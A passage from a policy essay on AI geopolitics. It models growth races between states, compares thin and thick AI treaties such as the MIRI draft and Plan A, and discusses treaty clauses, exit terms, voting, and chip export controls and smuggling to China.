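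The results depend heavily on how output affects the odds of winning a war. If the odds follow the square of the output ratio, as they might if a small material advantage decided battles, growth of 150% against 100% leaves the slower state with a 39% chance of winning, and war becomes rational. If the odds follow the square root instead, even growth of 200% against 100% leaves it with a 45% chance, and peace holds. It is hard to know which assumption is closer to the truth, because no two powers whose economies were growing this fast have fought a war.

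History suggests that the link between economic growth and power is loose. Japan had the world's second-largest economy for decades but kept fairly small armed forces. South Korea's economy is more than fifty times the size of North Korea's, but the North has survived with Chinese support, artillery within range of Seoul and, later, nuclear weapons. The claim that growth becomes power is therefore weakest between nuclear states and much stronger for middle powers without nuclear protection.

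### Whether slower systems must copy or submit

A leader might not need an army to make other states dependent. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether it could become dominant through growth alone, and leaves out the possibility that others would attack to stop it. The argument starts from a feedback loop in which a country turns output into AI and robots, which produce still more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In its simplest form, output at time t is

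Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size and k measures the strength of the loop. Take two countries with starting sizes of 1.2 and 1, and let k be 0.1. After five years their outputs are 3 and 2, and after eight years they are 30 and 5. The equation goes to infinity soon afterwards, so it can describe only a limited period. The two countries have the same economic system throughout. If growth works this way, making every country adopt the fastest system would not keep them equal, because the larger one would still pull away.

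Trade changes this result. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so a leader with a quarter of world output would fall behind a trading bloc of everyone else. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about 25%, while the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and on Forethought's figures a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Since a 25% share can't grow eightfold, the comparison works only if the rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.

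The leader would also have to give up a lot of trade, and no country can make advanced chips alone without a large initial loss of output. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that loss if fast growth would quickly make up for it. It gives more weight to the objection that laggards can copy technology the leader had to invent. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by having their AI instruct workers abroad, such as Germans in German factories, and the new machines would then be in Germany. A government could prevent this only by blocking its own companies' most profitable sales.

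A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest, unless others attacked or embargoed it. The reply is convincing about research secrets but less so about products, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

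A country can copy another's technology without copying its economic system. A state-directed economy, for example, can use a robot that a private firm designed. This is the best reason to doubt that slower-growing systems must adopt the faster one or submit to it. Much also depends on whether the slower systems can trade with one another. If three powers have 45, 35 and 20% of world output, the smaller two can outgrow the largest by trading freely with each other, but neither can do it alone.

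Two groups of countries have begun to form. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) reports that Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the technology for building AI, has expanded to include the European Union, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that a separate group of 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, has agreed to found that organization. Neither group is a closed trading bloc, but if they became closed, a world with several economic systems could split into two camps.

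Compute is already distributed more unevenly among countries than economic output. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The paper argues that a partnership of other countries could still build frontier models.

### How unlike systems have traded

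Countries with incompatible economies have traded under common rules before. In 1967 Poland, which had a planned economy, joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty before the World Trade Organization. New members normally lowered their tariffs, but a Polish tariff cut would have had little effect because state agencies decided what to import. Poland instead promised to increase the value of its imports from other members by 7% a year. Other members could keep special quotas on Polish goods but were supposed to relax them over time.

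The arrangement let Poland trade inside the system for more than twenty years without becoming a market economy, but its terms worked less well. The import target was set in money terms, so when prices rose quickly in the 1970s, Poland could meet it while buying few extra goods. Western European countries kept many of their quotas into the 1980s. In 1982, after the Polish government outlawed the trade union Solidarity, the United States withdrew Poland's normal tariff treatment on the legal ground that Poland had missed the import target, which shows how easily a technical breach can serve a political purpose.

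The American trade lawyer John Jackson described the general problem as one of "interface". In *The World Trading System* (1989) he compared different economies to computers of different designs, which can work together if something translates between them. His main example involves no cheating. If firms in one country carry heavy debts and can't easily dismiss workers, they keep producing in a recession and sell abroad at low prices. Firms in a country with easier dismissals cut production, lose sales and call this unfair. A duty on the cheap imports can act as a buffer, so that neither country has to change its labour law. Heavily automated economies would make this friction worse, since a robot factory costs almost as much to leave idle as to run.

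Interfaces of this kind have worked best for economies too small to disrupt other economies. Romania and Hungary followed Poland into GATT, but the Soviet Union never joined. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 under special rules on how other members could calculate fair prices for its goods. Those rules came under great strain once China became the world's largest exporter, and the United States began imposing its own tariffs in 2018.

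China has also used an interface between the two systems inside its own borders. From 1980 it opened special economic zones, such as Shenzhen, where foreign firms could operate by market rules while planning continued elsewhere. Because the zones succeeded, their rules spread to much of the country, and the boundary did not preserve the planned system for long.

The Soviet policy of "peaceful coexistence" dealt with security more than trade. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev declared that war between capitalism and communism was no longer inevitable. He expected communism to win through faster growth, and his party's 1961 programme promised to overtake American output per person by 1970. This seemed more plausible then than it does now, because the Soviet economy had grown faster than the American one in the 1950s. Paul Samuelson's standard economics textbook suggested in 1961 that the Soviet economy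 might become the larger of the two as early as 1984. The argument from competitive selection assumes that governments can tell which system grows fastest, but many experts misjudged the Soviet case.

The superpowers coexisted despite the Cuban missile crisis, but coexistence did not protect smaller states that wanted a different system. Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956, the year of Khrushchev's speech, and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Soviet system later collapsed without a foreign attack, after two decades of slow growth.

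### Ways to narrow the gap

States could agree on a common growth limit, as in Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for a verified American and Chinese slowdown. Countries would hold growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for compute, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a related limit that lets total production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States could have at most 80 million robots, and a permit for each would cost about $200,000.

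The review's main objection is that national caps have no obvious basis. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would reject a limit based on the number each country already has. The two would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. An equal percentage limit on growth would hold third powers at their present share. It also wouldn't help a country that can't reach it. If the limit is 100% and one country manages only 60%, the relative gap widens as fast as if the two grew at 150% and 100%. A limit low enough for every country to reach would make the fastest ones give up a great deal of growth and would require an extensive treaty.

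Plan A would also confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor. According to *Introducing Plan A*, this is meant to prevent an arms race and stop anyone from secretly using new technology to make something like a biological weapon. But the zones would quickly outgrow the rest of the economy. Suppose they begin with 10% of a country's output and grow by 85% a year, roughly the rate in Plan A's scenario for the early 2030s, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. After five years they would produce about two-thirds of the country's output, and foreign monitors would be watching most of its industry.

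Growth outside the zones could weaken the controls too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* acknowledges that a boom in consumer hardware might let someone gather enough ordinary chips to train dangerous AI. Plan A suggests capping those chips, redesigning them, or both if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

Other countries would receive data centres, access to AI and part of the wealth in return for following the rules, but they would have little real say. *Introducing Plan A* describes their inclusion as "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary. A middle power would have good reason not to rely on a share of wealth that depends on the goodwill of two other countries.

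Direct transfers could leave each country's economic system unchanged. With growth rates of 150% and 100%, two equal states would stay equal if the faster one gave the slower one 10% of its output each year to invest. If there were five equally slow states instead of one, the transfer would rise to 17%. The United Nations target for foreign aid is 0.7% of national income, and most rich countries miss it. Preventing war would cost less than preserving equality. With growth rates of 200% and 100%, a transfer of under 6% of the faster state's output would bring the slower one back to the threshold of 0.43.

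The deeper objection is that nobody might be able to make the faster-growing state keep paying, which is a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* finds that states would much prefer shared abundance to nuclear war if they could believe the promise to share. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that powerful AI could eventually enforce such promises, but states would need enforcement before they had AI they all trusted. They could reduce the problem by transferring machines and chips early and in small amounts. A country can keep using a factory on its own soil after the payments stop, whereas a foreign government can freeze its bank deposits or its shares in a foreign company.

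States could also insure one another against slow growth. Before knowing who would pull ahead, each would promise to compensate members whose share of world output fell sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI causes an explosion of progress. But the United States already has reason to think it will lead. If it puts its chance of being the faster state at 80%, and the scheme moves 10% of the leader's output to the other side, its expected loss is 6% of the leader's output, so it would join only if it greatly feared the alternative. Adding members would not spread the risk as it does in ordinary insurance, because if one country pulled ahead of all the others, they would all claim at once and only the leader could pay.

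The members would also need to agree on how to measure output across their different economic systems. During the 1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet economy was more than half the size of the American one, and many economists later thought this estimate was far too high. A government that sets prices could report slow growth to collect the insurance, or fast growth to frighten its rivals.

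## What a thin treaty would contain, and whether thin is enough

A thin treaty would leave out shared growth limits, transfers and insurance, because each would govern part of its members' economies. Capitalist and communist states signed two thin treaties during the Cold War, the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, and both are still in force.

### Models of thinness

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Its fourteen articles ban military bases, nuclear explosions and radioactive waste from the continent, and let each voting member inspect the others' stations at any time. Seven of the twelve claimed territory there, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty leaves these disputes unsettled, but provides that nothing a state does while it is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, so states have no territorial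 reason to send more people.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. It also contains a compromise between two economic systems. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies too. The treaty lets companies operate there, but each state must authorise and supervise its own companies and is responsible for what they do. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, making each state responsible for any data centre on its territory, whether the owner was a company, a ministry or a public fund.

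A treaty with China on superintelligence would not have to decide whether the technology stays in private hands. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A doubts that private ownership could survive such a deal, arguing that a government that thought superintelligence dangerous enough to need one would be unlikely to leave it to companies. The reader may be right about what governments would choose.

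The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty dealt with easier problems than AI. Antarctica had little economic value in 1959, and missiles on the ground could already do most of what nuclear weapons in orbit could do. When mining in Antarctica began to look possible, the treaty's members needed a further agreement, and in 1991 they signed a protocol banning it. Governments can add to a short treaty later, as they did here, but they would give up far more by limiting AI than they did by leaving Antarctic minerals in the ground.

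Rodrik and Walt (2024), in *How to construct a new global order*, offer a more general model, which they first proposed in 2022. States would sort disputed policies into four groups: actions that all of them prohibit, conflicts they can settle by bargaining, matters on which each acts alone, and problems that need many states to act together. They would not have to agree beforehand on which group each policy belongs in. A state acting alone could protect itself from harm but not try to punish or weaken a rival.

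Rodrik and Walt would prohibit economic policies that benefit a state only because they hurt others. A government that corners the supply of a mineral to raise its price gains what foreign buyers lose. A research subsidy may also hurt foreign competitors, but the government would want it even if it hurt nobody. By this test, a thin treaty should allow AI subsidies and ban sabotage for economic gain. The test would not prohibit training a dangerous frontier model, because the developer's gains don't depend on anyone else's loss. States would have to negotiate limits on development, as they do in arms control. Rodrik and Walt also admit that their scheme has little to offer if a major power's overriding goal is to dominate the others.

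### The argument for thinness

The case for a thin treaty depends on four premises:

1. The parties share a few vital interests, although their economic systems differ.
2. A few rules are enough to protect those interests.
3. States can check those rules without exposing everything else.
4. Each party gains more by keeping the rules than by breaking them.

If all four are true, a thicker treaty would add costs and quarrels without making anyone much safer.

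States find shared interests most easily where they have long experience of the danger. Rodrik and Walt see little disagreement between the United States and China about the ban on conquest or on attacks against ships in international waters, though the two would disagree about whether the ban on conquest covers Taiwan. The two governments have less common ground on AI. A government that thinks superintelligence is remote will see only drawbacks in a limit on development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants a worldwide halt. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concedes that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to one.

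Governments can want the same rule for different reasons. One may fear losing control of AI, another may fear mass unemployment, and a third may think it is behind in the AI race. Agreement on the rule is enough to get a treaty signed, but the different reasons make the treaty fragile. A state that joined because it was behind has less reason to stay once it has caught up.

The claim that a few rules are enough is harder to defend, because a state could respect every border and still build a system that escapes its control. Scher and colleagues argue that this must not happen even once. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is usually considered a success even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and North Korea left and built a bomb. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty with the same record would be a disaster. But imperfect rules can reduce most of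 the other dangers, such as invasion, sabotage and the theft of models. Whether a thin treaty is enough therefore depends mainly on how well its limit on the most dangerous development would work.

Checking that rule could expose a great deal, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. The MIRI draft would give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for any training run above a fairly low size. Defenders of a thin treaty can reply that it should limit things that states can count from a distance, such as chips and electricity. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. Under this approach, inspectors could see how much computing a state does but not always what it is for.

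The last premise, that a state is better off keeping the treaty, depends on how likely a breach is to succeed. Suppose a state values life under the treaty at 1, a decisive lead at 3, and a failed attempt that starts a race at 0.5. If its chance of gaining the lead is w, breaking the treaty is worth 3w + 0.5(1 − w), which is more than 1 when w is above 20%. If breaking the treaty also brings a 30% chance of a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, the state gains by breaking it only when its chance of taking the lead, assuming no catastrophe, is above about 37%.

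*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar case without these numbers. It argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence, above all that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. This is a strong argument against a race between near equals, but a weaker one when the leader puts its chance of success at 60% or thinks loss of control is unlikely.

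### The clauses

A treaty built on these premises might contain eight clauses.

| Clause | What it would require | What would fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Borders and systems | No conquest, and no force or subversion to change another state's economic system | A large power could absorb small ones while keeping every rule about AI |
| Civilian infrastructure | No sabotage of power, water, hospitals or payment systems | States could cripple one another without sending a soldier across a border |
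| Declared compute | A shared register of large data centres and their chips | Nobody could check the limit on development or see a breakout coming |
| Limit on development | No training of AI above an agreed ceiling | One state could gain a decisive lead, or lose control of a system, without breaking any rule |
| Containment | Each state keeps AI systems on its territory within bounds | A government could blame a company, or the AI itself, for damage abroad |
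| Incident notice | A prompt warning when a system gets out of control | Neighbours could mistake an accident for an attack |
| Dispute settlement | A standing body that hears complaints | A state that suspected cheating could only ignore it or abandon the treaty |
| Exit | Conditions and a notice period for leaving | States would refuse to join, or would leave in secret |

The clause on borders and systems has a precedent in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 capitalist, communist and neutral states promised not to change borders by force or intervene in one another's domestic affairs. The same document contained promises about human rights, and dissidents in Eastern Europe soon quoted them to their own governments. The most serious moral drawback of a strictly thin AI treaty is that it would leave such promises out, so a government could use AI to watch and punish its citizens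 without violating it. The practical defence is that China and the Gulf monarchies would probably stay out of a treaty with enforceable rules on domestic freedom, and it would then place no limit on what they build.

The ban on sabotage would need a careful definition of civilian infrastructure, because the same data centre may run a country's hospital systems and train its frontier models. If the treaty protected every such data centre, it would rule out the attacks that some proposals rely on to deter cheating.

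A duty to notify other states of AI incidents would place little burden on governments and has a good precedent. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments on both sides of the Cold War had agreed on a convention that requires a state to warn others of any nuclear accident that might affect them. Notice is even more urgent for AI accidents, because a country attacked by a system that had escaped from a neighbour would otherwise see only an attack from the neighbour's networks.

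Slow dispute settlement can still be useful. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. The two governments argued about it for six years, partly in a standing commission, before Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived because one radar did not threaten the United States within months. A breach of an AI limit might become a threat that quickly, so the body that hears complaints would need deadlines of days or weeks.

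A treaty would be worth signing even without a limit on development, since its other clauses would make accidental war less likely. Including a limit but no register of compute could be worse than having no limit, because the limit would hold back only the states that kept their word.

### Where a limit on development turns thick

A thin treaty can still set a strict limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, but each remained free to design its weapons as it liked. An AI treaty could likewise cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model without determining who owns the model or what it is for.

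A treaty becomes hard to enforce when dangerous training fits into a building that other states can't find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. By their figures, 16 of these chips perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days, so a hidden site just under that size could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ in a year. A treaty that relied on detecting large sites from outside could not reliably enforce a cap below that.

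The cap in the MIRI draft is 10²⁴, about 300 times lower. Enforcing it requires the treaty to cover every cluster of more than 16 such chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Satellites can't find a cluster of that size. Governments would have to search sales records, question technicians and send the police after smugglers, while foreign inspectors observed.

Better algorithms would push even a generous cap in the same direction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a dangerous model needs D operations today and a hidden site can perform H, the model will fit into the hidden site after

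t = ln(D/H)/ln 3 years.

Nobody knows D. If D were 10²⁸, purely for illustration, and H were 3 × 10²⁶, the answer would be a little over three years. Faster chips would shorten that, and a single discovery could too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress in one step.

When that time runs out, the parties have to look for ever smaller clusters or stop the research that makes small clusters dangerous. Either choice extends the treaty into laboratories and universities, which makes it thick. A thin limit can therefore hold back the most dangerous development for some years but not indefinitely. The number of years depends on D, and a government that suspects D is already close to H has good reason to want a thick treaty from the start.

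### Two thick designs

The MIRI draft takes that pessimistic view. It aims to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for several leading models of mid-2025. Runs above 10²² need approval and may use only techniques from an official list. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, so that developers can't get round the cap by improving old models.

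States would have 120 days to find their chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Companies could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely. The controls on research would go further than the controls on chips. Governments would punish people who worked on forbidden topics, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. They accept that the plan would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think a world in which one to ten people control a superintelligence would be worse.

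Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow AI development without stopping it. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal around 2028 or 2029, put new and existing chips into data centres that both sides can audit, and jointly raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the timetable given in *Introducing Plan A*, developers train more capable models quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

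MIRI's plan would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, while Plan A would make developers publish what happens in their research data centres, including training methods and model designs. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* treats this openness as central to the regime, because the parties would decide what to regulate by looking at one another's work. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private.

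*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, but only the register of chips fits that description. Plan A would also oblige private firms to publish their research, limit how fast economies may grow, and put new industry in zones that foreigners monitor. Arms control treaties rarely do any of these things. Around 2040, according to *Introducing Plan A*, governments would also give AI systems the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Each country would keep its own domestic policies, but it would no longer be sovereign in the ordinary sense. Measured by how much sovereignty countries give up, Plan A is thicker than the MIRI draft, even though each country would regulate its own companies and there would be no global regulator.

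Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors gave it a 3–15% chance. 80,000 Hours puts their estimates at 5–20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser description may explain the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has also changed his estimate since publication, according to Lawfare. Even if governments adopted the plan, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

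Friedman also reports the authors' estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which is a little over 6% a year at a constant rate. Combined with the two ranges for adoption, this implies a roughly 2% to 10% chance that governments adopt the plan and that it is neither collapsed nor seriously impaired a decade later. In the scenario, the agreement has to last about that long to reach 2040.

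Friedman's main complaint is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi tells such critics to find an alternative. A thin treaty is one, and it could probably be agreed sooner because it requires less. Scher and colleagues would also start small, with transparency and confidence-building, and add the harder controls as political support grew. Starting thin is risky because each year of delay adds more chips to find and better algorithms to run on them. A thin treaty should therefore include a register of compute from the first day, even if the parties can't yet agree on a cap.

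### How long it should last and how a state could leave

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) compares the ending clauses of eight agreements on weapons and the environment. None of them sets conditions for ending the agreement once it has served its purpose. They mostly cover early withdrawal by a member. An AI limit would need rules for both withdrawing early and ending the agreement, because an unnecessary limit could greatly reduce its members' economic growth.

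The ABM Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Even so, the treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States left in June 2002. The Americans had given notice the previous December, explaining that they needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not stop it, since the treaty let the departing state judge for itself what was extraordinary.

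New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years. In 2021 the two countries extended it for five more, the most it allowed, and it expired in February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but never withdrew, which the treaty allowed on three months' notice. It refused inspections and stopped sharing data, but said that it would keep to the limits. An AI treaty should treat a refusal of inspections as notice of withdrawal, because a limit that nobody can check offers little reassurance when a breakout might take only months.

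Finke recommends a first term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a state outside the treaty started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it.

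That reasoning suits a state that wants to leave better than it suits the remaining members. They need the notice to be at least as long as their response window, the time a state has to act on a rival's breakout before the resulting lead becomes decisive. A country whose models are seven months behind might not be able to do much in four months. A longer notice period would protect it but would tempt the leader to prepare in secret. The treaty could require four months' notice if an outsider threatens all the members and a year otherwise.

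Finke recognises a problem with a fixed term. If developers expect the limit to end on a known date, they will spend the last year preparing to race. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and number of battleships. Japan gave the required two years' notice to end it in December 1934, the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and the main naval powers began new battleships in 1937.

AI could make such a restart much faster, because chips would pile up while the limit was in force. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's worry that if a deal broke down, states would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A would address this by ensuring that each side could destroy the other's newer chips. A thin treaty that capped training but not chips would have no such safeguard, and leaving it would become more dangerous every year. Such a treaty would need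 either to limit new chips or to run for periods short enough to keep the stockpile small.

### Who would have a vote

Both thick designs begin with two powers. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China form an executive council, and each can veto its decisions. Other states may join the council later if the members agree. Until then, a company in India would need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors for any training run of more than 10²² operations. States that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to advanced AI chips.

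Plan A's membership is less clear. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes a recommendation for a deal "between all major world powers", and 80,000 Hours expects it to include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. But not every member would necessarily have a vote, and in *Introducing Plan A* the other countries are closer to observers.

The best reason for a small core is speed. If each voting state has a 90% chance of supporting a proposed change, independently of the others, two states will both agree 81% of the time, five will all agree 59% of the time, and ten will all agree only 35% of the time. Scher and colleagues keep the council small for this reason. The United States and China also have most of the compute, so a treaty without either of them would limit very little.

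The NPT fixed its privileged group in advance by recognising only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and tested its own device in 1974. The states with the most reason to refuse second-class membership are often those most able to build what the treaty forbids. Among AI powers, these would be the members of a possible third coalition.

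If three powers had equal votes, majority voting would let any two tighten the rules on the third, while unanimity would let any one block a necessary change. A treaty could require everyone's consent to raise the ceiling on development but let a smaller number lower it temporarily in an emergency. The MIRI draft has a version of this that lets the head of its technical body change the limits for thirty days without the council's approval.

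The Antarctic Treaty offers a middle course between limiting votes to a closed core of states and giving every member an equal vote. A state that joins gains a vote once it does substantial research on the continent, and 29 states now have one. In an AI treaty, a state or coalition could gain a vote when its declared compute passed an agreed share of the world total. This would give middle powers a reason to pool their data centres and declare them honestly. It would also reward building more of them, so only compute open to inspection should count towards the share.

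Taiwan doesn't fit any of these arrangements. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China considers it part of Chinese territory and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the NPT. International inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States. A clause on borders would have to leave Taiwan's status open, as the Antarctic Treaty leaves open who owns Antarctica.

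In a survey of foreign policy experts, 43% expected a binding treaty to concentrate frontier AI capability in fewer hands by 2035. Brandt and Segal conducted the survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, between April and June 2026, and report its 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. They found this result surprising and suggest that respondents may have had Cold War arms control in mind. More than 70% thought a treaty would make the rules on AI more coherent, and the largest group thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a wider agreement.

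The survey's sample was not representative. About 84% of respondents were based in North America and fewer than 1% in South and Southeast Asia, so the results are weak evidence of what countries such as India would expect. The question also did not specify the treaty's terms, which would make a large difference. The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use but forbid anyone to train a new one on the same scale. A country that had not built a large model before the treaty took effect could never legally do so, though it could still download openly released ones. Plan A would let companies in other countries catch up to the shared ceiling, and predicts that this would spread frontier AI more widely.

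## What crosses borders, and what a treaty could stop

A treaty clause on borders can forbid an invasion, but most AI technology moves between states without passing a border post. Chips are shipped as freight, trained models are sent as files, and researchers can take ideas abroad with them. Each needs a different kind of check, often best made deep inside the country of origin.

| What crosses | Best checkpoint | Who would run it | What it would miss | Delay for a determined state |
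|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories, ports and large data centres | Exporting state, helped by the importer | Smuggled and home-made chips | Months to a few years |
| Model weights | The data centre that stores them | The developer, under its government's rules | Theft, and models already published | None once a copy is out |
| Paid access to models | Customer accounts | The developer, on its government's orders | Resellers and disguised users | Days for light use, longer for heavy use |
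| AI agents | The data centre that runs them and the network they try to enter | Both states | Agents run from a third country | Hours to weeks |
| Research ideas and researchers | Laboratories, before publication | The researchers' home state | Conversation, emigration and independent discovery | Months to a few years |
| Goods and robots | Customs posts | Importing state | How a product was designed | Years for machines, none for designs |

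The delays are rough judgements about what a rich state could do, and only the one for chips rests on much data.

### Chips and rented computing

Chips are the easiest of the six to stop because they are physical goods that only a few factories can make. The United States already controls their export through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, the bureau no longer presumes that it will refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, and instead judges each case separately. It also requires a laboratory to test every shipment and asks applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

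Companies applied to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and the US approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and it was unclear how many of the chips had reached China, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

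China also restricted imports. In November about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (2026). The US Treasury secretary confirms in International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* that the H200 remains the most advanced chip Chinese buyers may have. The US still bans sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

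If all the approved chips had arrived, they would probably have added more computing power than smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by then, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100.

Some of the smuggling seems to pass through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that change ships in a third port. But a treaty that required members to exchange these records would give them an easy way to find suspicious routes.

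Stopping all the smuggling would have delayed China by months. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories. New computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If China's stock grew at the same rate, S million smuggled chips were worth

9 × log₂(1 + S/1.2) months.

That gives five to six months for the median estimate, and between three and eleven months for the full range.

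Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. From October 2023, American rules barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but it was unclear whether the ban covered renting them out. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese developers' published models contain numerical patterns that suggest training on banned Blackwell chips, according to a study described by The Indian Express. The patterns cannot show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them.

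The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China and other listed countries access to large amounts of computing power. They also need one to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting rules. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

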